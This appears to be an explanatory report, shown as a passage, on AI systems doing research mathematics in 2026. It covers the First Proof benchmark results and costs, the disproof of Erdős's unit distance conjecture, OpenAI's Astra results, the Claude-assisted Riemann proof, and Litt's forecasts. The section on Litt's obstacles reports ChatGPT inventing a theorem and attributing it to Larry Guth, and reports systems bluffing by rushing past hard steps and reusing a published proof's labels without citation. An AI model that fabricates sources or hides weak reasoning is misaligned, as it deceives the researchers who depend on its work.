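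Google DeepMind left much less room for doubt. Feng and colleagues pasted the ten questions into Aletheia unchanged, checked its answers with a prompt written in advance, and published the raw prompts and outputs. Nobody interacted with the system while it worked, even to ask what a sentence meant. The team emailed the solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

People still affected the score, because the team ran two versions of Aletheia and picked the better answer to each problem. One version had four correct answers and the other had five, counting the disputed problem 8, so choosing between them raised the total to six. Google arranged the expert reviews, and some of the reviewers had ties to the company. The team thanks Litt, among others, for help.

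### What a scaffold can supply

Litt's essay explains why he gave weight to these results even where people had helped. If a model can solve a problem after a one-sentence hint or eight hours of prompting by a person, it already has most of what it needs, and a scaffold can supply the rest. A scaffold is software that runs a model many times, checks its work and feeds results back to it. It can try a long list of possible hints and keep prompting long after a person would have stopped.

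If a model finds the key idea in 2% of its attempts, a user who tries 20 times has about a one in three chance of seeing it, while a scaffold that makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Two researchers solved problem 10 of First Proof by sampling answers from the public version of Deep Think and combining the best parts. Aletheia found an equally efficient method without their help, though it used far more computing.

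The argument also requires that the scaffold can recognise the right answer. At a 2% success rate, a hundred attempts produce about two correct proofs and 98 wrong ones. Aletheia declined to answer four of the ten questions, but three of the twelve answers its two versions gave were flawed, inadequate or about a different question.

### The graded round of June 2026

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some solutions from the first round were nearly impossible to check, and it was often hard to tell how much people had guided the AI. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, the organisers therefore ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They gave each system ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human contact, and allowed only publicly available models.

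Thirty specialists then reviewed the anonymous solutions as if for a journal, with two or three referees for each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to check the fix. Anthropic and OpenAI had donated to the project, but the organisers did not use company donations to pay its editors.

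| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. These scores only partly support the idea that a scaffold can supply what is missing. UCLA's scaffold passed on the same five problems as the plain model and cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil solved two problems that the plain model did not, and lost a likely seventh pass when OpenAI's service returned errors. Technical faults also hurt Momus's results. With only ten problems, a difference of one or two could be luck.

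First Proof (2026) ran a third round in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, so the scaffold again added two solved problems at a much higher price. Every problem was solved correctly by at least one system. In February, Litt had said that a system that could solve all ten original questions would be very useful to a professional mathematician.

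### The obstacles on Litt's list

In the essay Litt still saw five obstacles to autonomous research: truth-seeking, creativity, long tasks, learning about new objects, and cost. Of these, cost has weakened the most. Astra cost about $5 per solved problem in October, against $23 for OpenAI's model in June. Those problems were lemmas, but full results have also become cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each of the 372 results OpenAI released in October took $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the price per result was between about $1,100 and $11,000, well below the bet's limit of $100,000 per paper.

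The AI systems sometimes gave arguments that were convincing but not correct. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered problem 4 by inventing a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributing it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Referees also found that systems went through routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hard ones, which makes a wrong proof slow to catch. OpenAI at first thought its February answer to problem 2 was probably right, but later withdrew the claim.

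Researchers are building software to catch such errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes testing an AI checker on one of Aletheia's flawed proofs. The researchers first removed a second argument and spelled out an assumption that specialists usually leave unstated, because either could have distracted the checker from the real error. This made the task easier than refereeing the original proof. Lean checks proofs more reliably. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports that an agent writing its proofs in Lean solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs. For mathematics that can be expressed in Lean, a model's tendency to bluff matters much less than it did in February.

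The evidence on creativity is mixed. The three mathematicians who set June's problem 5, on a randomly fluctuating equation, had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil solved it by a different route, and its proof established a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. On problem 2, three systems adapted a proof that Richard Schwartz had published in the *Annals* in 2025, and two of them reused his labels without citing his paper. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof would solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. The organisers found that systems generally did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature.

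Problem 7 bears on whether AI systems can learn about new objects. Sucharit Sarkar and his collaborators had defined a new kind of space, and Sarkar wrote that the challenge lay in "comprehending" it. The question was whether every such space can be shrunk to a point. All four systems found a counterexample, including Momus, which solved no other problem. This is some evidence that AI systems can learn about new objects, though it is modest, because the definition fit on a page and the human authors found their own counterexample almost as soon as they looked for one. Working for months with an unfamiliar theory may require a different skill.

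First Proof reveals little about long tasks because it limits proof length and time. It does show that the time people need for a problem is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model. Problem 6 in June came from four to five months of work by two mathematicians, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. No system solved problem 4, on which Guth had spent a third of his time for about two weeks. Terence Tao, who worked on UCLA's scaffold, told Johnson that human experts are like climbers who patiently scout the terrain rather than jump. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of OpenAI's October results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, so AI could now solve at least some deep problems. First Proof's organisers still had no way to test whether AI can choose a good question or invent a useful definition.

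## What solved open problems showed, and how his forecasts fared

On Epoch AI's podcast in January 2026, Litt said the open problems that AI had solved so far were at the level of a middling or easy IMO problem. Four months later, an OpenAI model solved one that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 80 years, and OpenAI asked Litt to help check the proof.

### The unit distance problem

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2*n* pairs. Each interior point also has 12 neighbours at distance 5, four along its row and column and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five puts these neighbours one unit away, which makes about 6*n* pairs. Shrinking the original grid by a factor of √325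 instead makes about 12*n* pairs, because each interior point has 24 neighbours at distance √325.

Erdős reached *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a positive constant, by choosing better distances as the grid grew. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that this must happen in every arrangement, and he offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit, from 1984, is on the order of *n* to the power 4/3.

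In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing ever larger sets of points in which the excess stays above a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians, including Litt.

The grid works well because of how numbers factorise. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole and *i* is the square root of −1. Among these, 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Picking two factors from that pair, with repeats allowed, gives 3 + 4*i*, 5 and 3 − 4*i*, which all lie at distance 5 from zero. Quarter turns of these three produce the 12 neighbours. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes that split. The model kept a fixed set of primes and enlarged the number system:

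1. It took a series of number systems of growing degree, a measure of their size, in which the chosen primes split into more and more factors. The number of ways to combine the factors grows exponentially with the degree, and so does the number of elements of size exactly 1.
2. The whole numbers of each system, suitably rescaled, form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The model took a bounded block of this grid and projected it onto the plane so that no two points landed together.
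3. Adding an element of size 1 to a point of the block usually gives another point of the block, and their projections are exactly one unit apart.
4. Suppose each step up in degree multiplies the number of points by *A* and each point's partners by *B*. After *f* steps there are *N* = *A*^*f* points with *B*^*f* partners each, and *B*^*f* is *N* to the power log *B*/log *A*. That power stays fixed as *N* grows.

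The number systems must not become too spread out as they grow, or *B* falls below 1. A known construction by Golod and Shafarevich provides suitable ones. Litt knew that construction, so OpenAI's Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney approached him. He quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct and spent much of the following weekend thinking about variants.

In the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would need some 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. But any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. Sawin (2026) soon raised the excess to 0.014 in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*.

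The proof was autonomous by the standard of Litt's bet. Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, which produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex to improve the exposition. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to the *Annals* "without any hesitation". But the result was a single counterexample in discrete geometry, and the bet required repeatable work in number theory.

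### Why people had missed it

Most specialists believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. Those who looked for a counterexample had a reason to stop early, because the natural way to generalise the grid is to fix another number system and take larger and larger blocks of it. Sawin showed that this only recovers Erdős's own bound, whichever system one picks, so these results give no reason to try a series of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he called that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

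Litt called the unit distance disproof the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". In January he had stressed that famous conjectures rarely have short proofs. He now counted the disproof among the exceptions and suspected that "quite a few more" would follow. He suggested that researchers had fixed on a wrong belief, or that the solution needed ideas from a field they didn't know. If so, he wrote, mathematics has lost some good work because of the pressure to specialise.

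Melanie Matchett Wood's comment supports him. She believes the experts who wrote the *Remarks* could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Such a claim is easier to make once the answer is known, and Tsimerman warned against calling a finished proof obvious.

### Searching widely and digging deeply

Litt also said that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results had come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of the problems. Such a search can produce famous results even with a low success rate, and Wood pointed out that the public doesn't see the failures.

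Gowers suggested a way to judge which problems such a search will solve. He measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints amount to *k* yes-or-no choices, a system can try all 2^*k* combinations. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations, but thirty give over a billion. He guessed that the unit distance proof needed few hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He had spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture before he learned that it had disproved it. A proof would have alarmed him much more, because it seemed to require a major new idea, while he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

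The results that OpenAI announced on 1 August, shortly before Litt conceded, came from the same kind of search. The company called them "a selection of ten results" from testing its Astra model on open problems. According to 新智元's *突发！OpenAI下一代AI攻克10项菲尔兹奖级难题* (2026), OpenAI's Noam Brown said the model had also tried other problems and had not solved any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many attempts failed.

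That omission makes the reported cost hard to interpret. 机器之心's *OpenAI下一代模型Astra* (2026) gives about $2,000 for all ten solutions together, whereas Willison read the figure as the limit for each. Neither reading includes the money spent on unsolved problems, so the actual cost per result was higher.

The mathematics was harder to attribute to luck. According to 智东西's *OpenAI官宣下一代模型Astra！取得10大未解难题突破，附249页论文* (2026), Astra lowered the known limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions, improving the exponent for the first time since 1978. Such a limit must hold for every possible packing, so no lucky example can establish it. The model also proved a general theorem about two-player quantum games. Two of the other results were counterexamples, one of them a group (an algebraic system of symmetries) that finite permutations cannot closely approximate. Mathematicians had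 wondered since about 2000 whether such "non-sofic" groups exist. Thomas Bloom considered this result more important than the solution of the unit distance problem, which he had listed among Erdős's ten best problems a month before it was solved.

Astra produced the arguments, and OpenAI's researchers used it to write them up. Astra also translated each proof into Lean, and Quartz (2026) reports that the code contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step. By August, Gowers's reason for relief had largely gone, but Litt's description of how AI found its successes still held. Astra scored only 3% on the fixed list of Erdős problems from Adamczewski and Bloom, which shows how much a developer gains by choosing which results to announce.

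### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from a smooth estimate. Mathematicians usually state it as the claim that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. In August 2026 an Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Claude failed but improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of these zeros that lie on the line, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

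Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof on 20 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. By this account, Alpöge had the two of them try to combine two quite different ideas present in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the right analogous situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", making what he called tens of astonishing contributions.

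One of these concerned an argument by Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His method counts points by building a function that vanishes several times at each of them. A nonzero polynomial of degree *D* that vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points must satisfy *mN* ≤ *D*, so a larger *m* gives a tighter limit on *N*. Repeated vanishing is detected by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Ideas from the simplified setting led the pair to imitate repeated vanishing with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum over the numbers up to *X*.

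This proof was not autonomous by the definition in Litt's bet, because Alpöge chose the approach and guided Claude to the right setting for it. He also works for Anthropic and has some reason to be generous to Claude, so his own share was probably at least as large as he reports. On a strict reading, Litt's exception for the Riemann hypothesis would not have applied, though he had promised to decide unclear cases in Besiroglu's favor. The August attempt shows that an earlier version of Claude could not produce the proof alone, but not whether the November version could have.

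The proof is also evidence against the view that AI is limited to wide search. Nobody picked this problem from a list after a machine had solved it. Alpöge's timeline covers six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November, and the work explored one question in depth. If Claude did supply tens of unexpected steps, the proof needed a much longer series of hints than Gowers, in May, thought AI could manage.

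The Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven prize problems, asks whether the equations for the flow of a viscous fluid always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, writes that an AI model "helped the company" solve it and that a controversy about credit followed. "Helped" means that people may also have supplied ideas, so the result is poor evidence that the model worked autonomously. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was also working on the equations and held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. In November he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

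### The forecasts

Litt made most of his dated forecasts on the podcast, which Epoch AI released on 29 January 2026 but had recorded earlier. He called a conjecture "mildly interesting" if somebody had stated it in print and cared about it, and ideally if someone had spent at least a few hours on it.

| When | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI does high-quality research "probably in the next couple of decades" | Came far sooner: Gowers judged a result worthy of the *Annals* after 14 months |
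| January 2026 | AI autonomously resolves many "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year ("quite likely") | Right, and too modest |
| January 2026 | About 25%, or a little higher, for high-quality autonomous research by 2030 | Too low, as he accepted in August |
| January 2026 | AI has advantages over people in many areas of mathematics "within 15 or 20 years" ("very likely") | On course to come true much earlier |
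| January 2026 | AI autonomously solves no Millennium Prize problem in ten years | Undecided: Alpöge guided the Riemann proof, and credit for Navier–Stokes is in dispute |
| January 2026 | Zero or one Millennium Prize problem solved in ten years, by anyone | Wrong within a year: two solved |
| January 2026 | 15% that an existing human approach proves the Riemann hypothesis in ten years | Proved by a related route, with AI |
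| May 2026 | AI's "minimal" impact on algebraic and arithmetic geometry "will not last long" | Right |

Litt gave his 15% estimate with mathematicians' attempts to carry André Weil's proofs over from curves to the whole numbers in mind, not as the chance that AI would prove the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument proves the same theorem about curves by another method, so Litt was right about where a proof might come from. One event also does not show that a 15% or 25% forecast was unreasonable.

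His larger mistake was to expect a long gap between good research and the most famous problems. On the podcast, he said he thought AI could well reach the standard of the *Annals* "without starting to knock out Millennium problems". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came only four months after the unit distance proof. Other forecasters did no better. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical prediction for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and was still 2035 just before the announcement.

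### After the concession

Litt changed his dates much more than his view of what the models lacked. In January he had said he would look for a new definition, a good question, a theory, or a technique with no precursor in the literature. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview posted on 1 September, he still found the models weak at intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions, but he no longer treated these gaps as a reason to expect slow progress.

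In essays from the same weeks, Litt considered what would happen if the gaps closed. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), published on 11 August, comes from a talk at an OpenAI summit whose participants assumed that AI would become "robustly superhuman" at mathematics. Litt told a story, which he stressed was not a prediction, in which mathematical progress stalls anyway. Universities keep rewarding papers even after they take almost no effort to produce. Researchers feed conjectures to models as if playing a slot machine, and nobody reads the results, not even the people who post them.

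Some of this had already begun. Three groups had found very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and two of them said AI had found theirs. Anthropic had reproduced many of OpenAI's results. If everyone runs similar models on the same lists, much of the work adds nothing, a drawback of searching widely that Litt had not mentioned in May. He also wrote that models could nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, and that several colleagues now refused to discuss unfinished work for fear that someone would use AI to finish it first.

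In his story, translating proofs into Lean becomes cheap in 2028. Mathematicians can then trust that old theorems are true, but find it harder to trust the ideas in the papers, because the formal proof may differ from the written one. The Riemann proof raised a more acute version of this problem two years earlier than in the story, because Alpöge released the Lean code without a conventional paper. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day. Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before they could read an explanation of why.

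Litt answers his own gloomy story in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), dated 13 September. The essay assumes that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all of mathematics. Litt himself forecast only that the rapid progress of the past three years would continue for another year. He argues that proving theorems was always a stand-in for the profession's real aims, which he takes to be producing and understanding good mathematics and training good mathematicians. Even if a machine could answer every question people care about, someone would still have to understand the answers.

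Litt thinks it would be unwise to reward mathematicians for whatever AI does badly, such as asking questions or explaining results, because models improve faster than universities change. His proposals assume only that people can increasingly produce mathematical text without understanding it, which is a weaker assumption than superhuman AI. He wants to keep learning seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on professors' doors, even if journals and peer review don't survive in their present form.
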